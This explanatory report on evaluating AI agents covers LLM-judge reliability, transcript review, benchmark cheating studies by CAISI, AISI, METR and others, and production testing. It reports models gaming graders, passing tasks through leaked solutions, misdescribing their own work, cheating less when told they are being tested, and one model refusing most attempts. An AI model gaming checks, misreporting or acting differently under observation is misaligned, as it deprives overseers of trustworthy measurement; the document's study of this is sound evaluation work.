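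An evaluator can measure self-preference by comparing the judge's error rate on its own runs with its error rate on other agents' runs. The LongDS-Bench audit includes 90 answers from each agent, but Xu and colleagues report agreement by annotator, not by agent. Even if they reported it by agent, 90 answers each could reliably reveal only a large difference in error rate, of about 8 percentage points or more.

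Wu and colleagues instead had four models judge the same runs. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.81, and the researchers conclude that the scores depend more on the rubrics than on the choice of judge. The two Gemini models agreed the most, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that related models share some biases. Agreement among judges can't rule out a bias they all share.

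Correlation also ignores how strict a judge is. If one judge scores every run 0.1 lower than another, their scores still correlate perfectly. Strictness matters in ClawTrack because an agent passes a task only if its average score for the quality of its steps is at least 0.60. The 20 agents' averages on the text-based tasks range from 0.45 to 0.67, so a slightly stricter judge could fail many more runs.

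### Verdicts that change on repetition

A judge may give a different verdict when it grades the same run again. In KnownLieBench, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.1 each graded the same 60 dialogues three times. GPT-5.4 mini gave inconsistent labels five times, and GPT-5.1 did so once.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, deal with this by running the judge several times and taking a majority vote. They divide each task into subgoals, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and the judge decides on each one separately. If z is the share of judge runs that consider a subgoal achieved, and the task has G subgoals, the variance of the agent's progress score is

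Σ z(1 − z) / G², summed over the subgoals.

If the judge's verdicts split 6 to 4 on one of five subgoals and are unanimous on the rest, the progress score has a variance of 0.24/25, or a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Evaluators can use the variance to find runs that a person should look at. In one airline task, the judge's verdicts were unanimous on at least 17 of the agent's 20 runs and varied noticeably on only two. In one of those two, the agent had made up a price of $2,613, which led to further errors.

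A judge can be confident and still be wrong. Chong and colleagues interpret unanimous verdicts as a sign of confidence, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never changed a verdict in the KnownLieBench test, had a kappa of only 0.64 on the development set.

Taking the majority of several verdicts from an LLM judge reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a judge has a 20% chance of being wrong each time it grades any run, the majority of five independent verdicts is wrong about 6% of the time. If it is always wrong about the same 20% of runs, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, and the four extra verdicts add cost without improving accuracy. Evaluators can distinguish these two judges only by comparing their verdicts with human labels.

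### When experts disagree

Human labels also contain errors, which count against the judge. These errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 2% of runs contain a violation, and a labeller catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the good runs. Of 1,000 runs, the labeller flags about 30, but only 20 of those are real violations. A perfect judge would appear to miss a third of the violations, and its kappa would be 0.80. Using a second labeller and adjudicating disagreements removes many such mistakes. The LongDS-Bench audit had only one label per answer, so some of its 31 disagreements may be human errors.

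Experts may also disagree because the rule itself is unclear. For example, two reasonable people could differ on whether the airline agent breaks the ban on subjective opinions when it says an itinerary "now makes more sense". The label chosen in adjudication would then only reflect which of them was more persuasive.

In KnownLieBench, the judge also assessed whether the agent had pressured the customer, for instance by mentioning a deadline. Its answers differed from the human labels in about a third of cases. The researchers kept the answers for inspection but left them out of the score, which was sensible because people interpret the question differently and a better judge can't fix that.

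If a disputed question has to stay in the score, the evaluator can report a range. Suppose two experts agree that 68 of 100 runs pass and 24 fail, but disagree on the other eight. The pass rate is then between 68% and 76%, depending on how one reads the rule. The airline that wrote the rule can narrow the range by deciding what the rule means.

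## Reviewing the records of runs

A grader reduces a run to a score, and the same score can have different causes. An agent gets a 0 if it can't do the task, but also if its tools never worked or it refused to start. An evaluator has to read the transcripts to tell these cases apart. The transcripts can also show that an agent passed in a way the task was not meant to allow.

| What the transcript shows | Usual score | The score as a measure of ability |
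|---|---|---|
| A tool or the environment was broken | Fail | Too low |
| The agent refused to attempt the task | Fail | Too low |
| The agent had access to a leaked answer | Pass | Too high |
| The agent broke the task's rules | Pass | Usually too high |

### Refusals and tool faults in 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 cybersecurity tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, and AISI analysed the 6,390 transcripts. The scores looked plausible. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

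But about 30% of the runs by one model, labelled B4, were unusually long. In these runs, 95% of B4's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". A refusal did not end the run, so the exchange went on for about 800 messages. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve tasks that the model had never attempted.

How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. If they were spread evenly, each task still had about seven real attempts. A task that B4 could solve 20% of the time would then have a 79% chance of being solved at least once, compared with 89% for ten attempts. If B4 always refused the same 30% of tasks, it could not score above 70%. B4 barely used its main tools on seven of ten tasks that no model solved, which suggests that the refusals were at least partly concentrated on particular tasks.

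Other faults were less obvious. Three models called tools in fewer than 75% of their messages, although they could make progress only by calling them. Some stopped partway through a task and declared it impossible or asked the user for help. AISI does not know how many more tasks these models would have solved without the faults.

AISI's researchers first noticed B4's refusals when they read a sample of failed runs. They then plotted the lengths of all the transcripts, which doesn't require a language model, and saw how common the refusals were. AISI also used GPT-4.1 to scan a subset of messages for statements such as refusals. The scan found almost none for the newest model from B4's developer, but a keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of that model's transcripts. AISI therefore recommends checking results by several methods. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement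 cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,000 for each kind.

### A review pipeline

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators have language models select the runs that people should check. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, built such a system. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it works:

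1. The evaluator writes a rubric for each benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
2. An LLM reviewer receives the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the task's intended solution.
3. For each suspected problem, it gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. The system combines the verdicts of three reviewer models. CAISI's published figures count detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

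While the rubric is in development, people read the flagged runs and use what they find to improve it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too many runs, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a run the reviewers missed. It also recommends storing the human labels so that evaluators can test later versions of the system against them. The reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution, and clearer rules in the tasks reduced false alarms.

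The human check has to be thorough. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed the runs that a grader had flagged for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the flags looked like false alarms because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the account did not match the code the model had submitted.

Reading flagged runs shows how many flags are wrong, but not how many cases the reviewer missed. Evaluators can estimate the misses by testing the reviewer on known examples. Suppose it flags 60 of 1,000 runs and people confirm 54. If it also catches 45 of 50 known examples, its sensitivity is about 90%, and the true number of cases is about 54/0.9 = 60. With only 50 examples, the sensitivity could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, so the true number could be from 56 to 69.

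This estimate assumes that unknown cases are as easy to detect as known ones, which is doubtful because somebody has already found the known ones. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs avoids this assumption. If people read 200 of the 940 unflagged runs and find no cases, they can be 95% confident that at most 14 of the 940 (about 1.5%) contain a missed case. The drawback is that they have to read 200 transcripts that probably contain no cases.

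### How often agents cheat

CAISI used its system to search its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

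The definition does not require the model to break a stated rule or to know that it is doing anything wrong, so a model can "cheat" merely because the evaluator forgot to state a rule. The word describes a fault in the measurement and is not necessarily a judgement about the model. CAISI's *Background* argues that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a valid measurement, and that a loophole makes comparisons unfair because models that keep to the spirit of the instructions score lower than those that don't.

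CAISI reports how many of its logs contain a successful solution that was due to cheating:

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also shares of all runs, including failures. Cheating in 4.8% of runs would account for 6% of the passes if agents passed 80% of runs, but almost half if they passed only 10%.

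A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found far more cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. With an ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without cheating. This means 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Those passes made up 15.4% of all runs, about 50 times CAISI's figure for Cybench. The models, test conditions and review methods all differed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap. But the gap is large enough that CAISI's low rates are not good evidence that cheating is rare in other evaluations.

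Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when instructed not to. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so some of those four increases may be due to chance.

When cheating is rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs. When it is common, an LLM judge can check every run for violations and mark those runs as failures. CAISI also recommends closing the loopholes and publishing transcripts. It learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether agents should have it.

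### The UK study of five models

In July 2026, AISI published a study of attempted cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating more narrowly than CAISI does, as a shortcut or workaround that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. An LLM monitor read the transcripts, and AISI tested it on cases that people had already identified. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

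| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates are lower bounds on attempts to cheat, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's rates of successful cheating. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated those results. Checking for attempts still delays the results. One task was impossible because of a configuration error, and a model's attempts to cheat on it set off a security alert at AISI but did no damage.

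GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points if the runs are independent, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and suggests that training methods matter more, but five models from two developers are too few to settle the question.

Asking models whether they had cheated did not work reliably. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules.

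The models' written reasoning was not a reliable signal either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases, because the model determines when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. A reviewer therefore needs to see the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning.

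A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In an environment designed to tempt models into taking shortcuts, peralice added a line to the prompt saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These are quick experiments in a single environment, and peralice calls them tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary use.

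### METR's time horizon

Cheating had its largest documented effect on a score in an evaluation by METR, the nonprofit whose study of SWE-bench solutions was described earlier. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task at which the agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

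METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h/t),

where p is the probability of success and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the right-hand side is 0 and p is 50%. With β = 0.5, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on tasks about a seventh as long.

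A model may always solve some tasks at the length of its 50% horizon and never solve others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to game. It still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the set has too few long tasks.

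Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, under a confidentiality agreement. In its summary of the results, METR reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

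| Cheating runs count as | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, and at that rate the difference is about a year and a half of progress. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

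A simplified example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose an agent makes 60 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 20, fails honestly in 20 and cheats its way to a pass in 20. With β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate at 16 hours | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20/60 = 33% | 6 hours |
| Missing data | 20/40 = 50% | 16 hours |
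| Successes | 40/60 = 67% | 42 hours |

The transcripts are identical in all three rows, but the horizon changes by a factor of seven. In a real analysis, the rule also changes the slope of the curve, which can increase the effect. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks by cheating and those passes count, the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task in the set.

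METR's usual rule treats the restrictions as part of the task. This suits a buyer, who won't be satisfied with work that broke them, and it means a model gains nothing by cheating. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, so scores under this rule can underestimate its ability. An underestimate is the more dangerous error for someone who wants to know whether a model could do serious harm.

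Dropping the runs avoids guessing what the model would have done without the shortcut. The remaining runs give a fair estimate only if the model would have succeeded equally often in the dropped runs. That is doubtful, because a model may be more likely to take a shortcut when it is stuck, which would make the estimate too high. Dropping runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a capable model, which explains the very wide interval.

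Counting runs that used a shortcut as successes makes sense if the evaluation is meant to measure what a model can achieve by any means, or if the rule it supposedly broke was unclear. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts may affect how often models cheat. However, a shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test is weak evidence that the model could complete a week-long project outside the test.

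For most buyers, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures, but METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Rerunning the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would be better than choosing a rule for the old runs. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

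The scoring rule also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both. The rule had made a smaller difference for GPT-5.4. Its horizon was 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours if the cheating runs count, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report.

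Other choices in the analysis have smaller effects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, while the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation tested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In data on 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

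In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including designing new AI evaluations, which METR's own researchers score. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Human scoring leaves no automatic grader for an agent to game, but it is slower and subject to the disagreements between experts described in the previous section.

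### The trust-layer audit

Transcript review can also test individual passes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, did this in October 2026 with Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. They tested five models in the same scaffold. On 50 of the tasks, the models had 84 recorded passes between them, and a pass counted as trusted only if it cleared four checks:

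- Running the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output gives a pass.
- The values in the answer can be traced to a computation or a legitimate source in the transcript.
- The agent made no seriously false claim about its work.
- Five new runs of the task all end in the same score band (pass, partial or fail).

Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%, 95% interval 15.0 to 32.6%) cleared all four checks. The check of the grader left 50 passes, and the stability check reduced these to 34. Both follow fixed rules. The other two checks, which partly rely on an LLM judge, removed another 15.

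GPT-5.6 Sol failed the traceability check on 12 of its 18 passes and had two trusted passes. Claude Opus 5 failed it on 3 of 20 and had eight trusted passes. With so few passes per model, the intervals overlap, and Sediqin and colleagues do not present the results as a ranking.

### How strict is the combined test?

It would be wrong to conclude that 77% of the passes were false. Some failed because the researchers lacked evidence, not because they found a fault:

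| Check | Passes that failed it | Evidence of a fault | No verdict possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader gives a pass again | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Answer is traceable | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| No seriously false claim | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Result is stable | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The researchers could not run the grader offline for ten of the 84 passes, and such passes fail automatically. Leaving them out raises the trusted share only slightly, to 25.7%. Because a pass can fail several checks, the number with evidence of a fault in the recorded run itself, rather than in its repeats, is between 23 and 52 of the 84 (27 to 62%).

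The result is also lower simply because each pass had to clear all four checks, as with the strict success rates described earlier. The shares of passes that cleared each check were 60%, 63%, 92% and 76%. If the checks were independent, about 26% of passes would clear all four, close to the actual 22.6%.

The stability check measures the agent's reliability, while the other three checks concern the recorded run. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the probability that five new runs all succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a valid pass would fail the check about 41% of the time. The check is also noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had unstable results on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set of runs, but on 46.0% in another set that covered 50 of the same tasks.

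The stability check is too lenient in one respect, because it tests only whether the new runs agree with one another. One of the 19 trusted passes belongs to a Gemini model that scored 0 in all five new runs. Excluding that pass lowers the trusted share to 21.4%.

The traceability check can also err in both directions. The researchers read all 49 GPT-5.6 Sol runs that failed it, including runs without a recorded pass, and confirmed in every case that the transcript contained no computation or legitimate source for the answer. They acknowledge that this does not prove intent to cheat, and a model can sometimes work out a value without writing down the steps. When they planted unearned answers in clean runs, the check caught 36 of 38 in one form but only 2 of 45 in another.

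The figure was higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2%) cleared all four checks, though the set of models was partly different. The main reason for failure was instability, which affected 68 passes. Sediqin and colleagues also report each check separately, and these results are more useful because different failures need different responses. A buyer can deal with an unstable agent by checking its work and retrying, but an answer without a traceable source calls for a closer look at how the agent got it.

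## Surveys and reports from organisations that use agents

An organisation that uses an agent daily can check it in ways that a benchmark developer cannot, because it has real requests, staff who know the right answers, and customers who complain about mistakes. Few organisations publish what they find. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, a testing programme in Singapore and companies' engineering blogs, and it is more about how organisations test than about how well their agents work.

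### How teams check the agents they deploy

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They received 306 survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described agents in production or pilot use. The interviewed teams worked on tasks such as insurance claims, voice services and software incidents. Fourteen had agents in production, and six were running pilots.

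Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which the researchers define as a set of tasks with expected results. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of the agent. Of the other five, one built a benchmark from scratch with expert labels, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. In regulated fields such as insurance, teams could not find public data, and building a test set took months. One supplier gave each client's agent different tools, so a single benchmark would not have worked for all of them.

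Only 31 of the 86 answered the survey's question about how they check the agent's output. Of these, 23 (74%) said that people check it, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they relied on most. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human checking could plausibly be from 57% to 86%.

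Human checking often means that an expert approves the agent's suggestion before it is carried out. For example, an agent proposes a repair to a computer system and an engineer decides whether to make it. This prevents harm, but the approval rate is a poor measure of accuracy because the engineer may approve a wrong repair that looks plausible. Similarly, people in the LongDS-Bench audit described earlier agreed with a label more often when they could see it.

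Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. An agent that only drafts reports needs less testing than one that issues refunds, so a team without a benchmark is not necessarily careless. These figures date from 2025, and agents have since become capable of much longer tasks.

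All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. On two of these teams, the judge gave each response a confidence score. Experts reviewed the responses with low scores, as well as a random sample of those with high scores to catch confident mistakes.

### Singapore's testing programme

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives the results of a pilot that paired 17 organisations with 16 outside firms to test the organisations' applications. The foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot in February 2025. Each application had to be live or close to launch, and the testers had to examine the whole application, not just its language model. The applications included a summariser of medical reports, an airport's virtual concierge and an anti-money-laundering assistant. Only three used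 a language model to direct an agent's workflow, so most of the lessons come from simpler systems.

Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or generating relevant test data, and no other problem affected more than five. Public benchmarks were useful for general risks such as offensive content, but they couldn't test answers drawn from a bank's internal documents. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but people had to annotate them again before a program could use them for grading. Other testers wrote synthetic cases or simulated users.

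Test questions can also be faulty, as the testing firm Resaro found when it examined a legal search tool in a later round. Small changes in the wording of a legal question can change the correct answer, so Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* warns that a question without enough context makes the results unreliable.

Most testers used a few hundred cases, too few to rule out rare failures. In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

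LLM judges graded 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the report's text and table disagree), and people reviewed about as many. AI Verify Foundation concludes that LLM judges are often necessary because human grading does not scale, but that they need careful prompts, extensive comparison with human labels and continued monitoring. Two examples show why experts should help write the criteria. A judge of "faithfulness" might check that the source supports each statement, or only that the source does not contradict it, and an invented detail can pass the second check. A judge of summaries might give every fact equal weight, although a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps is useless even if the rest is complete.

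At Changi General Hospital, the tester SoftServe relied less on the judge by adding two checks in ordinary code. One compared the facts the system extracted from a patient's reports with facts an expert had verified. The other applied the decision tree in the medical guidelines to the extracted facts and compared the result with the correct recommendation. If the extracted facts are right but the final recommendation is wrong, the error must come from a step after extraction.

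*Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a case study from the later round, is more favourable to LLM judges, which it credits with avoiding human fatigue and subjectivity. However, an LLM judge can still make the same mistake every time.

The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows what makes testing difficult but not how well the applications performed. It continued in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The new case studies cover several agents, but some of the studies give few figures. *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* (2026) says that a set of accounting agents "performed reliably" on about 100 documents, but gives no error rate. Even if the agents had made no errors on 100 independent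 documents, their true error rate could still be 3%.

### Test sets drawn from real use

Shopify, which runs software for online shops, tests its assistant on a sample of real conversations with merchants instead of trying to anticipate every request. Shopify's *Building production ready agentic systems* recommends that at least three product experts label each conversation. The company compares its LLM judge with these labels and treats the experts' agreement with one another as the highest agreement the judge can reach. Shopify raised the judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.02 to 0.61, close to the experts' 0.69, according to an article on DEV Community, a site for programmers.

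A judge could score higher than the experts' kappa of 0.69. Both experts' errors lower their agreement with each other, but a perfect judge's agreement with an expert would be lowered only by that expert's errors. Suppose half the conversations are good and everyone's errors are independent and equally likely on good and bad conversations. A kappa of 0.69 between two experts then means that each is wrong about 8% of the time, and a perfect judge would have a kappa of √0.69, or 0.83, with either of them. A judge with a kappa of 0.61 would be wrong about 13% of the time, so it could still improve considerably.

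Explyt, the company behind the *AgentLens* benchmark, found tasks for its coding agent by asking programmers what they had done that day or the day before. It gave more weight to recent activities, since people may misremember what they usually do. It also grouped anonymised summaries of customers' conversations by topic and wrote new tasks for large groups that the benchmark did not yet cover. *AgentLens* reports only small, informal comparisons between its LLM judge and human graders, and leaves a formal study for later.

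A company without much traffic can build tests from its business records. *Taming Complexity* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how Microsoft engineers did this for a customer's chatbot, which was to replace an old tool for managing product changes. They wrote templates for common tasks, filled them with real business data to produce hundreds of cases per task, and had a language model play the user. The simulated user must never correct the chatbot's mistakes, because doing so could make a failing run pass. But cases from the same template are closely related, so they do not amount to hundreds of independent tests.

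The main metric in this framework, the "reliability score", averages the share of expected tool calls that the chatbot made and the share of expected arguments that it supplied. It does not measure consistency over repeated runs. A chatbot that creates the right support ticket and then an unwanted second one still scores 100%, because it made every expected call and supplied every expected argument. Separate precision scores reflect the extra call, but a company that looks only at the reliability score would miss it.

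### Setting a threshold before release

The recruitment company impress.ai had its hiring agent tested in the Singapore programme. One part of the agent interviews job candidates by chat on its own. According to *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* (2026), the testing firm Asenion compared the results with acceptance thresholds set in advance. An LLM judge graded the responses, and people could override its grades. New models must also pass such a check before they reach customers.

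When Asenion tested attacks on the agent, it stopped testing a risk category at the first successful attack and counted that category as high risk. If no attack succeeded, it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 1%, which takes 299 independent attempts.

This rule rarely passes a bad agent but often fails a fairly good one. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing all 299 attempts. At 0.5% the chance is 22%, and even at 0.1% it is only 74%. Stopping at the first failure also gives the tester a poor estimate of the failure rate, which makes it hard to tell whether a later version is better. A company that wants to track progress has to complete all the attempts.

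The two companies spent about 220 hours on the test over four months. They spent some of this time building an interface, because the agent was accessible only through a login session and its developers had not designed it for outside testing.

### Why a passed test expires

A test result applies to one version of the agent, handling one mix of requests with one set of tools. All of these can change in live use, and the resulting loss of accuracy is often called drift. The judge can also change, which shifts the agent's score even if its work stays the same.

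| What changes | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A new product brings unfamiliar questions | Add recent requests to the test set |
| Model | The provider replaces it with a newer one | Run all tests before switching |
| Tools, data or rules | The refund policy changes | Update the answer keys, then run the tests |
| Judge | A new version is stricter | Have it regrade old runs that people have labelled |

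Suppose an agent handles 95% of common requests correctly and 60% of unusual ones. If a tenth of the test requests are unusual, it scores 91.5%. If the share of unusual requests in live use later rises to 40%, its accuracy falls to 81%, even though the agent has not changed. The company could have predicted this drop if it had scored each kind of request separately.

Pan and colleagues found that upgrading to a newer model can break a working agent, because its prompts, scaffolds and tests have become fitted to the old model's behaviour. For this reason, one team that builds a software-development agent runs older models alongside newer ones.

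Explyt runs its benchmark every night to catch such regressions in its coding agent. In the experiment described earlier, the quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 points between identical runs, so scores from two nights could differ by up to about 2.6 points by chance. A developer who sees a smaller drop should repeat the run before looking for a cause.

If the pass rate falls after a change of judge, the company can have the new judge regrade last month's runs. If the new judge scores those runs lower than the old judge did, its strictness explains at least part of the fall. Human labels on the same runs show which judge is more accurate.

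Sampling live output can reveal problems that a fixed test set does not contain. Every night at Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, LLM judges score fresh samples of output from its AI features. People review the examples that fail, and teams receive alerts. People also check 5% of the marketing text that the judges approve. ZenML's *Multi-Path AI Evaluation Framework for Marketplace Trust and Safety* (2026), which summarises Thumbtack's account, notes that the account does not say how often the judges agree with people. Most of these features write text and do not act as agents, but the method is the same for agents.

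The more conversations a company reviews, the sooner it is likely to notice a problem. Suppose an agent has 10,000 conversations a week and its failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, adding 200 failures a week. The company wants an alarm that goes off by mistake in fewer than 2% of normal weeks. If people review a random 1% of conversations, the alarm has a 21% chance of going off in the first week, compared with about 70% if they review 5%.

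### Failures and the tests that could have caught them

Shopify built an agent that turns a merchant's description into an automated workflow, such as a rule for handling certain orders. DEV Community reports that the agent scored well on 300 handwritten examples but was not ready for production. The examples probably did not resemble what merchants actually ask. Chance is a less likely explanation, because a score of 90% on 300 examples, for instance, would have a margin of error of only about ±3.4 points. Toloka, a data company that worked with Shopify, warns that agents and their judges can do well in tests and then lose accuracy on merchants' real phrasing.

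A sample of real requests would probably have exposed this, but a company has none before its first release. It can start with a small group of users, and several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released their agents to employees first. The Shopify agent also needed a test of what its workflows do, because a workflow with a wrong condition can look correct and fail only when an order arrives. The tester should run each workflow on made-up orders and check the result.

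*CityInsights* (2026) gives more detail about a failure that testers caught before launch. City Developments Limited, a property company in Singapore, built a chatbot in which a supervisor agent passes managers' questions to specialised agents. Each manager is allowed to see data from only some parts of the business. The testing firm Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different permissions to ask about four areas of the business, and compared the answers with what each account was allowed to see.

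The chatbot refused direct requests for restricted data. It also refused an indirect request at the start of a conversation, but complied with the same request after several legitimate questions. A test set of single questions would have missed this, however many it contained. The testers also asked for the same figure in different words and sometimes got "unknown" although the database had a value. (Another of their examples, a lease length of 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another, could simply be rounding.)

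After the company fixed the access problem and the inconsistent figures, Knovel repeated its tests. Both fixes worked, but the chatbot now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, though it had done so properly before. Retesting only the repaired functions would have missed the new fault. The two rounds took the tester about 240 hours, which helps explain why companies are tempted to skip the second round.

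### Do test scores predict results in use?

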